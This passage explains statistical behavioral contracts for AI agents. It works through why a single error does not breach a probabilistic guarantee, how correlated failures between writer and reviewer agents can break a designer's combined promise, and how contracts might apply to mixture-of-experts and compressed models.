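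A contract can instead make a statistical guarantee. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, define a contract as met if, among other conditions, an agent keeps all its strict rules throughout a session with at least a stated probability. One wrong answer doesn't break such a contract, just as it doesn't contradict the earlier description of A as normally right 95% of the time. Suppose A guarantees that 95% of its answers are correct, and it gets 70 of 1,000 wrong. If errors were independent, an expert that met the guarantee would get that many or more wrong less than 1% of the time, so A has very probably broken its contract. But about 50 errors would have been acceptable, and nothing distinguishes those from the other 20, so the breach can't be traced to particular answers.

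Statistical guarantees can also hide a design fault when components make the same mistakes, as the lidar and camera detectors did when both missed the deer. In an experiment with 18,000 missions, Bhardwaj and colleagues had two agents running the same model work in sequence. Both agents failed on 90% of the missions where either did. Suppose a writer and a reviewer are each guaranteed to fail at most 10% of the time, and a designer multiplies the two rates and promises that both will fail only 1% of the time. If their failures were as closely linked as in the experiment, both could fail about 9.5% of the time, breaking the designer's promise even though each agent met its own guarantee.

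The experts inside a mixture-of-experts model don't have contracts, because developers train them jointly with the router and don't specify which tokens each expert should handle. A contract an engineer wrote after testing an expert would be only a hypothesis, as would a statement of where a learned router should send each query.

For a compressed model, a developer could write contracts based on the original model. These would require the compressed router to choose the same experts as the original, and each compressed expert to come within a set tolerance of the original's output for the same input. Each part could then break its own requirement, but neither would be at fault for reproducing the original model's mistake on a token.
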